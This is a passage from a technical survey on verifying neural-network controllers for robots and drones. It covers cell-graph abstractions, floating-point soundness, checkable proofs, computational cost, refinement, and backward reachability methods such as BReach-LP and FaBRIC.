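Adding the outside state to the graph and to U(0) solves the problem. Marking every cell without arrows as unsafe would be enough for the corridor but not for the drone, because the slower states in its cell still produce arrows. The states beyond X don't form a convex set, so the solver needs one query for each side of X. A drone in a rectangular room has four walls and four velocity limits, so each cell needs eight queries. A graph with 6,400 cells needs 51,200 of these queries, far fewer than its 41 million pairs of cells.

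A drone that exceeds the modelled speed enters the outside state, which counts as a crash. A wider velocity range makes this less restrictive but requires more cells.

### Collisions between time steps

The theorem covers the robot's position only at the time steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. In the room with the wedge, suppose a robot moves 1.5 metres east in one step, from (6, 0.5) to (7.5, 0.5). Both points are in free space, so the move is safe in the model, even though the robot would have to pass through 75 centimetres of the wedge.

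One repair is to enlarge the obstacles. Suppose the robot's path in each step, straight or curved, is at most D metres long. Every point on the path is then within D/2 of the step's start or end position. If the path touches an obstacle, at least one of these two positions is within D/2 of that obstacle, so it is enough to count every position within D/2 of an obstacle as a collision.

A drone with a limit of 1 metre per second in each direction can fly diagonally at 1.41 metres per second. With steps of a tenth of a second, it covers at most about 14 centimetres per step, so a margin of half that, about 7 centimetres, is enough. If the drone has a radius of 20 centimetres, the total margin is about 27 centimetres. With steps of a full second, the margin for motion alone would be about 71 centimetres, which is a lot in a room 4 metres wide. The sensor formulas must still use the true obstacles,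 without either margin.

The other repair is to check the path itself, which can be done with linear inequalities if the path is straight and the obstacle is convex. If both ends of the path lie on the outer side of the line through one of the obstacle's edges, the whole path stays on that side and misses the obstacle. A path can therefore hit the obstacle only if, for every edge, at least one end lies on the inner side. SMC can search for a move that meets this condition as it searches over ReLU phases, because each edge offers a choice between two linear conditions. If the solver finds one, the start cell goes into U(0).

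This test can produce false alarms near corners. For example, a move from (5, 1.5) to (7.5, 2.5) passes 30 centimetres north of the wedge's tip, but no edge has both ends of the move on its outer side. The test would still usually reject fewer moves than a wide margin, since it allows a fast robot to fly close to a wall if it stays on the same side.

### Rounding errors

Deleting an arrow is sound only if the solver is right when it reports that no solution exists. In 2019 Sun and colleagues acknowledged that the solver's floating-point arithmetic may introduce errors and that they had not analysed them.

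Floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the final result therefore depends on the order of the operations. In double precision, for instance, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate real verification results. They efficiently found counterexamples for a trained network that a complete verifier (one designed to prove every true claim) had certified as robust, meaning that small changes to an input would not change the network's answer. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

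Those results come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often errors occur by accident. But the robot method relies on the answers to 41 million queries. If one in a million were wrong, there would be about 41 errors, and a single missing transition can cause a dangerous cell to be certified as safe.

Careful modelling prevents some of these errors, but it doesn't protect against bugs in the solver. The constraints for an inactive neuron include t < 0, but numerical solvers generally can't handle strict inequalities. Replacing it with t ≤ 0 is harmless because both phases output zero at t = 0, whereas t ≤ −0.000001 would exclude real states and could delete real arrows. Slightly enlarging each target cell also makes a small rounding error less likely to remove an arrow.

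The robot's onboard computer also uses floating-point arithmetic, so the network it runs differs slightly from the one in the equations. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier has to account for rounding in the network as well as in its own calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) continues research on this problem. For the LiDAR robot, one could bound the difference between the exact and the computed command and treat it as a small error in the motion. This rounding error is probably much smaller than the motors' errors.

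### Proofs that a separate program can check

Verifying the solver's code would also justify trusting it, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature network verifier, which is a complex software library. Instead, the solver can produce a proof with each answer, and a much simpler program can check the proof.

When the solver finds a solution, no separate proof is needed because, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out, one can check the solution by running it through the network. Here that means simulating one step of the robot. An incorrect solution would only add an arrow, which cannot make the safe set unsound.

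For the answer "no solution", the proof uses Farkas's lemma. It concerns a list of linear inequalities Az ≤ b, where z contains the unknowns. The list has no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

In other words, one can multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number, add the results, and obtain an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. Finding the multipliers may be hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

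In the original corridor, three sets of multipliers prove that no robot moves from cell 7 to cell 4:

| Phases | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | p ≤ 7 and −p ≤ −8 | 1 and 1 | 0 ≤ −1 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | −p ≤ −6 and p ≤ 4 | 1 and 1 | 0 ≤ −2 |
| Both active | −p ≤ −6 and 2p ≤ 8.5 | 2 and 1 | 0 ≤ −3.5 |

The first inequality in each row comes from the limits of cell 7. The second comes from the neuron's phase or, in the last row, from the requirement that p' = 2p − 4.5 is at most 4. The three rows cover every phase assignment, so they prove that the arrow doesn't exist.

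*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes the general form of these proofs as a tree. Each branching point splits the proof into cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive, and each leaf has a list of multipliers. The checker confirms that the branches cover all cases and that the sum at each leaf is impossible.

According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one list of multipliers grows only linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions involved. The number of leaves is a bigger concern. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proofs from Marabou, a widely used verifier, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

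SMC would have a similar problem. Each contradiction it finds could come with its own multipliers, and the SAT solver could add a proof that no phase assignment satisfies all the resulting clauses. But some regions in the 2018 experiments each produced tens of thousands of contradictions.

The checker must itself be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that a program inside Marabou normally checks Marabou's proofs, and recommends an independent checker with a proof of its own correctness. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposed one for Marabou's proofs, written in the theorem prover Imandra. It uses exact arithmetic, which avoids the rounding errors that Marabou's earlier checker was prone to. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) added a formal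 proof that the core of the checker applies Farkas's lemma correctly.

More recent work aims to make such proofs less dependent on a particular verifier and more practical. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines a format based on exact fractions that any solver can use, so nobody has to trust the solver. *PICID* (2025) combines proofs with clause learning and includes both solving and checking time in its performance measurements.

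The sensor formulas also complicate exact checking of the LiDAR robot. They contain sines and cosines of the beam angles, and most of these values are irrational for a scanner with 270 beams. An exact checker would need to round them to fractions and allow for a tiny error in the readings. The network's weights don't need rounding, because every floating-point number is already a fraction.

A correct proof shows only that the constraints have no solution. If a programmer enters the wrong sensor formula for a region, the checker will still accept a correct proof from those constraints, but the proof won't describe the actual robot.

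### How closely the model matches the robot

The remaining premises concern the physical robot and its surroundings. Extra arrows can cover many departures from the model, as long as they have known limits:

| Assumption | Can extra arrows cover a departure from it? |
|---|---|
| The motion follows x' = Ax + Bu exactly | Yes, if the error per step has a known limit |
| Every step has the same length | Yes, by treating the variation as an error in the motion |
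| The laser readings have no noise | Yes, if the noise has a known limit |
| The scanner keeps its heading | Yes for small deviations, but not for turns |
| The map is accurate | Yes for small errors in the positions of edges |
| The obstacles never move | Only if all their possible positions are known |

To allow for errors in the motion, one replaces the equation with

x' = Ax + Bu + w

where w can be any vector within known limits. A cell then needs an arrow to every cell that some state can reach with some value of w. The new unknown only adds linear constraints to the transition check, and the proof by induction works as before.

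In the original corridor, the method can tolerate an error of up to half a metre per step and still keep all three safe cells. From cell 4, for example, the next position is below 3.5, so an overshoot of half a metre still leaves the robot below 4. A larger error adds an arrow from cell 4 to cell 5, and the search then rejects all three cells. It is correct to reject them, because a robot that overshoots by more than half a metre at every step eventually drives into the far wall.

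A safety margin around the walls would not have the same effect. A robot at 4.499 is safe if it moves exactly as modelled, but if its first move overshoots by 3 millimetres, it lands above 4.5 and eventually crashes into a wall 3.5 metres away. In another chapter of the thesis, on planning routes for teams of robots, Sun handles disturbances by enlarging the areas to avoid. That works because an additional feedback controller keeps each robot within a fixed distance of its planned path. The LiDAR robot has no such controller, so its errors can grow from step to step.

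Some errors in the motion are avoidable. The simple drone model ignores the effect of acceleration on the position during a step. If the acceleration u stays constant for the whole step, which lasts h seconds, the exact rule for position p and velocity v is

p' = p + hv + ½h²u

which is still linear and only changes the matrix B. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and steps of a tenth of a second, the simpler rule is wrong by 1 centimetre per step. Limits on the motors are also easy to include. If they can't deliver more than u_max, the actual command is u_max − max(0, u_max − u), which amounts to one more ReLU.

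Errors in the readings, the heading and the map all affect what the network receives. Bounded noise would add an unknown error to each reading, but near the border of a region a small disturbance can cause a large error. At (3, 1.99), the eastward beam hits the wedge after 3.995 metres. If the scanner turns 1 degree to the north, the beam passes the tip and travels 5 metres to the wall. The transition checks therefore have to allow for the formulas of both regions within a strip along each border. For a deviation of 1 degree, the border that runs west from the tip needs a strip of up to 12 centimetres on each side.

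A door that may be open or closed requires two maps. If the door stays in one position throughout the run, the robot is safe if it starts in a state that is in the safe set for both maps. If the door can move during the run, starting in such a state isn't enough, because the robot might go through the open door to a state that is safe only while the door stays open. In that case, each cell needs the arrows from both maps before the backward search begins.

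A person walking through the room is much harder to include. The person can block any beam at any distance, so the network might output almost any command. The graph would need so many extra arrows that probably no cell would remain safe. The requirement would also need to change, since a person can walk into a robot that is standing still.

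## What the abstraction costs and which safe states it misses

With smaller cells, the method can certify more of the safe states but needs many more solver queries. The number of queries follows directly from the definition of a cell.

### Counting the cells

Since each cell combines one region with one interval for every coordinate other than position, the number of cells for r regions and n state coordinates is

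N = r × (b₃ − a₃)/ε × … × (bₙ − aₙ)/ε

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the limits of coordinate i and ε is the interval length. If all the ranges are equal, this is r × (range/ε)ⁿ⁻². The drone has n = 4 and eight intervals for each velocity coordinate, so it has 64 cells per region. A more detailed model might also include the drone's two tilt angles and their rates of change. It would have n = 8 and, with eight intervals each, 8⁶ = 262,144 cells per region.

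Samari and colleagues describe this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, as exponential in the number of state and input coordinates. Here the inputs do not contribute to it because the network determines the command in every state.

The number of regions grows much more slowly, roughly as the square of the number of beams. The counts that Sun and colleagues give for a workspace with 12 vertices show this:

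| Beams | Regions | Regions ÷ beams² | Time to divide (s, 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| 38 | 2,418 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 23,347 | 1.62 | 8 |
| 218 | 76,337 | 1.61 | 37 |
| 298 | 142,487 | 1.60 | 87 |

The number of regions rose by a factor of 9.7 between 38 and 120 beams. Exponential growth at that rate would give about 350,000 regions at 218 beams, over four times the actual count.

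Extra vertices had a smaller effect. With 38 beams, going from 8 vertices to 12 raised the count by 31 per cent, from 1,851 to 2,418. One possible reason is that additional obstacles block some of the segments and shorten them.

### Counting the checks

The method needs at most N² transition checks, one for each ordered pair of cells, plus the queries for the outside state. The number of times the network must be analysed is therefore quadratic in the number of regions, not exponential as Sun and colleagues say. It does grow exponentially with the state dimension, because N² contains the factor (range/ε)²⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾. For the drone, halving ε multiplies the number of pairs by 16.

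The totals below are illustrative because nobody has measured them. They assume 2.6 seconds per check and 108 seconds to pre-process a region, which are 2018 timings for a network with 82 neurons in two layers. They also assume that the robot's state is only its position, so each region is one cell.

| Regions | Pairs | All checks | Pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 (8 beams, 8 vertices) | 12,321 | 9 hours | 3 hours |
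| 2,418 (38 beams, 12 vertices) | 5.8 million | 176 days | 3 days |
| 23,347 (120 beams, 12 vertices) | 545 million | 45 years | 29 days |
| 142,487 (298 beams, 12 vertices) | 20 billion | 1,700 years | 178 days |

Adding velocity makes even the first row impractical. With 64 velocity squares, 111 regions give 7,104 cells and 50 million pairs, which would take about four years. Pre-processing need not take longer, because one run per region is enough. However, the algorithm published in 2019 pre-processes every cell separately, which takes 64 times as many runs as necessary for the drone. The 2018 version even puts the pre-processing inside a loop over pairs of cells.

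The last rows may overestimate the time needed, because small regions usually have fewer possible phase assignments and so might take less time to check. Current solvers would also be faster. But even at a millisecond per check, 20 billion checks would take 235 days, and including the drone's velocity squares would increase this to about 2,600 years.

### Running fewer checks

Most pairs of cells are too far apart for the robot to move between them in one step, so Sun and colleagues first test aggregate cells, the merged regions they get from a few primary lasers.

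Suppose the 137 regions from eight beams are used as the merged regions for the 298-beam division. Each then contains about 1,040 of the smaller regions. If a robot starting in a typical cell can reach three merged regions, the solver needs 137 merged checks and about 3,120 individual ones, instead of 142,487 checks without merging. The total time falls from 1,700 years to 38 years.

With m merged regions, each cell needs about m + 3N/m checks, which is smallest when m is the square root of 3N, or about 650. This is roughly the number of regions that 20 beams produce, and it would reduce the total to 15 years. Several levels of merging would reduce it further.

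As defined, a merged region groups cells by position alone, so it covers every velocity. If the solver can't rule out a move into a merged region, it must check all 64 of the drone's velocity squares individually for every region inside.

If the length of a step is limited, an implementation can skip distant pairs of regions without calling the solver. Suppose the 142,487 regions lie in a room of 8 by 4 metres and the robot moves at most 14 centimetres per step. A circle of that radius covers about 0.2 per cent of the floor, so only around 300 regions are within reach of any one region. This leaves 43 million checks, which would take three and a half years. The limit has to follow from the model, for example from the range of speeds it allows or limits on the network's commands. Otherwise the implementation might omit arrows for steps the robot can take.

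The checks are also independent, so they can run in parallel. A thousand processor cores would finish those 43 million checks in about 31 hours. But parallel computing doesn't change the exponential growth. Each extra coordinate with eight intervals multiplies the number of pairs by 64, so two would multiply it by 4,096, which is more than a thousand cores can offset.

We could also avoid testing pairs of cells by computing where the robot can go from each cell. Each phase assignment that pre-processing finds maps part of the cell to a convex set, and the cell needs an arrow to every cell that this set overlaps. In the 2018 experiments with 82 neurons, no region had more than 55 possible assignments, so 142,487 regions would produce at most about 7.8 million convex sets. An ordinary computer could probably handle these in hours, although the number of cells would still grow exponentially.

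### The missing complete run

Sun and colleagues reported the stages separately in the 2018 and 2019 versions of their paper. Neither version includes a complete run, the number of arrows in a finished graph, or a computed safe set. Sun's 2022 thesis reprints the same tables without adding a complete run.

The experiments therefore don't show how much of a real safe set the method finds. It is also unclear whether the network experiments divided the workspace finely. Their region labels, such as A14-R1, seem to name a merged region and one region within it. The labels in the table go no higher than A19 and R3, so the workspace may have had only dozens of regions.

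Abstractions with thousands of cells can be practical if each arrow needs little computation. Another chapter of Sun's thesis describes NNSynth, a tool that designs controllers for systems with random disturbances. In one test, the temperatures of five connected rooms had to stay between 18.8 and 21.2 degrees for eight time steps. Six intervals per room gave 6⁵ = 7,776 cells, and the controller had 441 possible commands. NNSynth finished in 319 seconds on one processor core, while an earlier tool, AMYTISS, took 34,640 seconds, or almost ten hours. NNSynth's controller kept the temperatures in range with an average probability of 95 per cent.

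NNSynth is fast partly because it uses a trained network to suggest commands and then considers only 49 commands per cell. It evaluates the network at a single point in each cell. This is acceptable during design because the tool builds and analyses its own controller from the suggestions. It would be unsound for verifying an existing network, which may give a dangerous command elsewhere in the cell.

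### Unsafe labels and spurious paths

An unsafe label does not prove that any particular state in the cell is unsafe, because the label may come from a spurious path, which is a path to a collision that no robot can follow.

For example, suppose a drone flies towards a wall at almost 1 metre per second and slows by 0.2 metres per second at each step of 0.1 seconds. It stops after about 30 centimetres. If the velocity intervals are 0.25 metres per second wide, a drone that slows from 0.98 to 0.78 stays in the interval from 0.75 to 1. In the graph, its speed can then be anything in that interval, including 0.98 again. The graph therefore contains a path on which the drone brakes at every step but its speed stays in that interval until it hits the wall.

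To remove this path, the velocity intervals have to be narrower than the change in velocity in one step. With ε = 0.125, the drone must leave its velocity interval every time it brakes, but there are 16 times as many pairs of cells to check. Shorter time steps require even narrower intervals. If each step lasted a twentieth of a second, the drone would slow by only 0.1 metres per second at a time.

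Simulation can confirm some unsafe labels. The closed-loop system is deterministic, so simulating a run from one state takes little computation. If a run from a cell labeled unsafe crashes, the cell contains a dangerous state. If no simulated run crashes, the cell may still contain one, but it is a good candidate for splitting.

### An empty room with four beams

The published method can also reject every state because of geometry alone. Without the wedge, the earlier room of 8 by 4 metres is a single region for a scanner with four beams (east, north, west and south). That region touches the walls, so the method rejects it whatever the controller does.

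Suppose the robot's state is its position and the network commands an eastward move of 0.05 times the difference between the eastward and westward distances, and likewise for north and south. This moves the robot a tenth of the way to the centre of the room at every step:

x' = 0.9x + 0.4

y' = 0.9y + 0.2

The robot can never hit a wall unless it starts on one, yet the method certifies nothing. Four more beams along the diagonals would not help, because they would divide the room into seven regions that all touch a wall. Six would have a side on a wall, and the seventh, a diamond in the middle, would touch the north and south walls at its tips.

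One could give the walls their own cells and treat the space between them as a separate cell. That would be enough for this controller, because no move from inside the room reaches a wall. But if even one position inside led to a crash, the method would reject the whole room again.

A grid of squares is more widely useful. All squares that touch a wall remain unsafe, while this controller makes all the others safe:

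| Side of each square (m) | Cells | Time for all pairs at 2.6 s | Share of room certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 44 minutes | 38% |
| 0.5 | 128 | 12 hours | 66% |
| 0.25 | 512 | 8 days | 82% |
| 0.125 | 2,048 | 126 days | 91% |

Each row halves the width of the uncertified strip along the walls but takes 16 times as long as the row before.

### Splitting only some of the cells

Adaptive splitting uses fewer cells by dividing only those that the method has rejected. Certified cells never need to be split, because no state in the certified set can leave that set, however we divide the other cells. In the empty room, splitting only the squares along the walls gives 92, 224 and then 500 cells, compared with 128, 512 and 2,048 for the full grids, and certifies the same area.

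Much of the earlier work also remains valid after a split. The pieces inherit the region's sensor formula and its list of impossible phase combinations. If a cell had no arrow to another cell, its pieces have none either, so the solver only has to recheck the arrows that existed.

In the eight-cell corridor, the safe set was 1 ≤ p < 4. Splitting cell 5 in the middle extends it:

| Piece | Next positions | Arrows to |
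|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | cell 4 and itself |
| 4.5 to 5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | itself and cell 6 |

The lower piece has no path to a wall, so the safe set grows to 1 ≤ p < 4.5. The split needs at most six new checks if we skip checks from a piece to itself, while starting over with nine cells would need 90.

A cut at 4.4 would extend the safe set only to 4.4. A cut at 4.6 would not extend it at all, because the lower piece would still contain positions above 4.5 from which the robot crashes.

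Counterexample-guided refinement, a technique from model checking (the automated verification of finite models), uses unsafe paths to decide where to split cells. It takes a path from a cell to a collision and uses a solver to check whether any real trajectory follows it. This query contains one copy of the network for each transition in the path, so long paths are harder to check than single transitions. If no trajectory follows the path, the method splits a cell to remove the path, then repeats the search.

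In the original corridor, the shortest path from cell 5 to an initially unsafe cell is 5 → 6 → 8, which is spurious. Splitting cell 6 at 5.5 removes this path, because cell 5 then has an arrow only to the lower half, which has no arrow to cell 8. One of the next shortest paths goes from cell 5 through the lower half of cell 6 and cell 7 to the outside. This path is real, since a robot that starts at 4.95 follows it and crashes.

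The search has already shown that not every state in cell 5 is safe, but it has to continue to find the safe part of the cell. Cutting off exactly the positions that follow the path, which are those above 4.9375, starts the same endless series of cuts that ruled out a finite bisimulation. After each cut, the lower piece still contains a position from which the robot crashes, so these cuts certify nothing new here. Cutting the cell in the middle instead certifies part of it as safe at once.

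The middle of cell 5 happens to be the ideal place to cut here. If the critical position were 4.3 instead of 4.5, the first cut would gain nothing, but halving the lower piece at 4.25 would work. Repeated halving is therefore a sensible fallback when choosing cuts from the paths would never end.

An implementation also needs a rule for choosing which cells to split. One option is to prefer rejected cells with an arrow to a safe cell, because some of their states may be safe. In the corridor, this rule selects cells 1 and 5 but not 6, 7 or 8. But it can't select anything in the empty room with one region, because no cell there is safe yet.

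Sun's thesis includes an algorithm for adaptive partitioning in its chapter on designing controllers, but the chapter on verification uses the fixed cells. Adding refinement to the verification method would be fairly simple, and users could stop refining at any time because every intermediate safe set is sound.

### Why the largest safe set may be out of reach

Even with refinement, the method may never find the largest safe set. How close it can get depends on the robot's motion, as the drone example shows.

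Consider the drone's motion along one axis between walls at −1 and 1 metre. The network commands an acceleration of −p, which always points towards the centre. With steps of a tenth of a second and air drag that removes a fraction c of the speed at every step, the motion is

p' = p + 0.1v

v' = (1 − c)v − 0.1p

Without drag, p² + v² grows by exactly 1 per cent per step. The drone swings further and further until it hits a wall, unless it starts at rest in the centre. The network can't damp the swings because it doesn't receive the velocity as an input. If the method certifies nothing here, it misses only one safe state.

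With c = 0.02, the swings get smaller. The quantity p² + 0.2pv + v² shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so the drone is safe if it starts inside the largest ellipse of this form that fits between the walls. A grid of 600 by 600 cells is fine enough to certify nearly all of this ellipse. The cells have to be small compared with how much the swings shrink in one step, which is why the grid has 360,000 of them for only one position and one velocity coordinate.

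With c = 0.01, drag exactly cancels the growth. The quantity p² + 0.1pv + v² stays constant, so every trajectory remains on one ellipse. The safe states are those whose ellipse fits between the walls, about 78 per cent of all states with positions and velocities between −1 and 1. Yet the method cannot certify even one cell as safe with any finite division into straight-sided cells.

This is because the motion preserves area, so a set that no trajectory leaves must map onto itself, apart from parts with zero area. The trajectories also never repeat, and each one comes arbitrarily close to every point on its ellipse. The set would therefore have to consist of whole ellipses or rings between them, which finitely many straight-sided cells can't form. Refinement could continue forever without certifying anything, although a single curved boundary, such as a barrier certificate provides, would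 prove the drone safe.

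## Computing backward reachable sets without a fixed grid

The cell method divides the whole state space before anyone knows where the dangerous states are. Another approach starts at an obstacle and works backward one time step at a time, computing the set of states from which the network steers the robot into it. These sets can lie anywhere and have any size, so the method needs no fixed grid. The hard part is finding which states make the network produce a given control output.

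### Why a network cannot run in reverse

Without a neural network, computing backward is often no harder than computing forward, because one can solve the equation of motion for the earlier state. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives two reasons why this fails for a neural controller. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so a zero output is consistent with infinitely many inputs. The weight matrices also usually have no inverse. For example, a layer that reduces 540 laser numbers to 30 weighted sums loses information even if every neuron is active.

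In the eight-cell corridor, the network commands a move of zero when the laser reads either 5 or 3.5 metres, so the command alone doesn't determine where the robot is. Some researchers design invertible networks, but a method that required them would exclude most existing controllers.

### Bounding the backprojection set

Rober and colleagues distinguish two sets. The backreachable set of a target contains every state from which some command within the motors' limits leads into the target, and it doesn't depend on the network. The backprojection set contains only the states from which the network's own command leads there. They bound the backprojection set in three steps:

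1. Ignore the network. For each state coordinate, solve two linear programs to find the lowest and highest values from which some allowed command leads into the target. These limits form a box around the backreachable set.
2. Within this box, use linear bound propagation to find two affine functions of the state that enclose the network's command.
3. Solve the linear programs again, now allowing only commands between the two functions. This gives a smaller box that still contains the whole backprojection set.

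The network appears only in step 2, which runs it forwards.

In this example, the target is cell 8 of the corridor, which covers positions 7 to 8, and the motors allow moves from −0.5 to 3.5 metres. Step 1 gives the positions from 3.5 to 8. Neuron 2 changes phase at position 4, within this range, so the bounds in step 2 are not exact. The lower bound on the next position is 2p − 4.5 and the upper bound is (11p − 19)/6. The upper bound reaches 7 at p = 5.55, and the lower bound exceeds 8 beyond p = 6.25, so step 3 gives the positions from 5.55 to 6.25.

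| Set | Positions |
|---|---|
| Backreachable set | 3.5 to 8 |
| Over-approximation of the backprojection set | 5.55 to 6.25 |
| True backprojection set | 5.75 to 6.25 |
| Under-approximation of the backprojection set | 5.75 to 6.09 |

The over-approximation contains every position from which the robot enters cell 8, and some from which it doesn't. It suits an obstacle because a robot that starts outside the set cannot hit the obstacle in one step.

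The last row contains the positions from which every command between the two bounds leads into cell 8. It leaves out some positions, such as 6.2, but a robot that starts inside it certainly reaches the target. We need this guarantee to prove that a robot arrives at its goal. If the target is an obstacle, we can use the same kind of set to prove that the robot crashes.

Splitting the backreachable set at position 4 would make the bounds exact in both parts and remove the error. Rober and colleagues' method can split the set this way, but doing so requires solving more linear programs.

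### Several steps back, and two tests

To go back further, the algorithm BReach-LP uses each box as the target for the next round. With n state coordinates, N pieces per step and τ steps, it solves 2nNτ linear programs. For the four-dimensional drone, ten steps without splitting would require only 80. However, the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of coordinates, so this method doesn't fully avoid the exponential growth that limits the cell method.

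Each box includes some states that don't belong in it, and these become part of the next round's target, so the errors accumulate. A second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, recomputes the boxes with the added requirement that a trajectory pass through all the later boxes and end in the original target.

Rober and colleagues first tested BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP on a double integrator, an object that moves along a line with its acceleration set by the network. The network had two layers of five neurons and had learned from a model-predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead. BReach-LP took 1.3 seconds, and its final box was about 23 times as large as the smallest box around the true set. ReBReach-LP took 3.4 seconds and reduced that ratio to less than four.

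The second test used a ground robot whose inner control law makes its motion linear, so its state is just its position. A network with two layers of ten neurons had learned to steer the robot around a square obstacle. The robot started in a small area directly in front of the obstacle, where some starting positions lead past it on one side and others on the other.

Forward analysis failed here because it computed a box around all the positions the robot could reach after each step, and a box that contains positions on both sides of an obstacle also contains the obstacle. Any other convex shape would have the same problem. Splitting the starting area helps only if the cut exactly separates the starting positions that lead to one side of the obstacle from those that lead to the other, since otherwise one piece still contains both. The backward boxes stayed close to the obstacle and did not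 touch the starting area, which proved the robot safe for nine steps. The backward calculation took 2.35 seconds, and the forward calculation took half a second.

Rober and colleagues also trained a faulty controller that steers the robot into the obstacle from some positions. The fifth and sixth backward boxes overlapped the starting area, so ReBReach-LP correctly did not certify the controller as safe. The overlap alone would not have proved a crash, because the boxes are over-approximations.

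Both algorithms stop after a chosen number of steps, but an empty box can extend the proof beyond that number. If the box for some number of steps is empty, no state in the modelled range reaches the obstacle in that many steps. No state can reach it in more steps either, as long as trajectories stay within the range, because a longer path would have to pass through a state that reaches the obstacle in that many steps. This can happen when the controller avoids the obstacle from everywhere. It doesn't happen in the corridor, where each backprojection set of the space beyond the far wall is half as long as the one before, so none is ever empty.

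### Splitting the target as well

Splitting the backreachable set into ever smaller pieces eventually stops helping. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, trace this to how information passes from one step to the next. The algorithm computes the first box using accurate bounds on the network for each small piece. The second box requires bounds that hold across the whole first box, and these are looser. Using more pieces in the current step cannot tighten the bounds in later steps. Rotated boxes fit the true set better but have the same limitation.

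To fix this, they also split the target and trace each part backward separately. All the boxes then stay small, so the bounds stay accurate at every step. Splitting only the target works poorly, because even a small target can have a large backreachable set.

On the double integrator, with five steps, splitting both the target set and the backreachable set reduced the error almost tenfold for the same computation time. In one comparison, splitting only the backreachable set into 144 pieces left an error that further splitting could not reduce. Splitting the target into 16 parts, and the backreachable set of each part into nine pieces, also gives 144 pieces per step, but the error was close to zero. This method was tested only on this two-dimensional system, and splitting a target into four along each coordinate would give 4,096 parts in six dimensions.

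### FaBRIC: nonlinear motion

The linear programs in these methods require linear motion. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) extend backward analysis to nonlinear systems and combine it with forward analysis. FaBRIC stands for Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification.

A car's sideways motion, for instance, depends on its speed times the sine of its heading. Akinwande and colleagues choose a set of points in the state space, compute a lower and an upper limit for the function at each, and connect the limits with flat pieces. The true function lies between the two surfaces. They then encode these surfaces and the network's ReLUs in a mixed-integer program and solve it twice per coordinate to get a box around the backprojection set.

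The DRiPy algorithm doesn't need limits on the motors. It starts with the whole operating range, computes a box, then uses that box as the new range, where the surfaces fit more closely. It repeats this until the box barely shrinks or ten rounds have passed. In the corridor, neuron 2 never changes phase over the box from 5.55 to 6.25, so a second pass gives exact bounds and the true set from 5.75 to 6.25.

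They tested three systems from the ARCH competition for closed-loop verification: a cart with an actuator (TORA) and a car, which have four state coordinates each, and an aircraft's attitude control, which has six. For the medium-sized networks, the table gives the time and the size of the box after five steps back, as a share of the operating range. HyBReach-MILP is the earlier method for nonlinear systems.

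| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one pass | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, 0.004% | 2.6 s, 0.004% | 5.2 s, 0.001% |
| Car | 4,981 s, 23% | 55 s, 2.1% | 125 s, 0.6% |
| Attitude | 1,903 s, 63% | 91 s, 4.3% | 1,060 s, 0.02% |

Refinement makes a practical difference here because a box that fills 63 per cent of the operating range is of little use. HyBReach-MILP often hit the 900-second limit per solver call, which made its boxes larger.

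The boxes cover only states in the operating range, so a trajectory that leaves that range needs separate treatment, much as the cell graph needs an outside state. In the printed settings for the car, the range covers speeds from −1 to 1, but the car starts at about 1.5, outside that range. This may be a misprint.

### Proving arrival

To prove that the robot reaches the goal, Akinwande and colleagues need a box inside the backprojection set. If disturbances affect the motion, they include in this set only the states that reach the goal under every disturbance. For an obstacle, they include every state that could reach it under some disturbance.

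Three methods propose such a box. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre. CRISP simulates many sample states and finds the largest box among the samples that reach the goal. CLEAN finds the largest box that contains no failed sample. Sampling does not check the states between samples, so a proposed box is accepted only if its forward over-approximation lands entirely inside the goal.

CRISP gave the best results overall. For the medium-sized networks, its boxes after five steps were 0.2 per cent of the goal's volume for TORA, 3.4 per cent for the car and 0.07 per cent for the attitude controller. The attitude controller's box took over an hour and a half to compute. Nobody has computed the true sets for comparison, but a proof of arrival succeeds only if the robot's predicted states fit inside these small boxes. The earlier tool BURNS produced a box almost twice as large for TORA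 but no usable box for the other two systems.

### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC divides the time horizon between forward and backward analysis. To prove that the robot avoids an obstacle, it computes forward over-approximations from the starting states and backward ones from the obstacle. It then checks that no forward set intersects the obstacle and that the last forward set doesn't intersect any backward set. To prove that the robot reaches the goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside an under-approximation of the states that lead to the goal.

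A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, so Akinwande and colleagues used at least three forward steps for each backward step. These are the times in seconds for the medium-sized networks:

| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only, both proofs | FaBRIC, arrival | FaBRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
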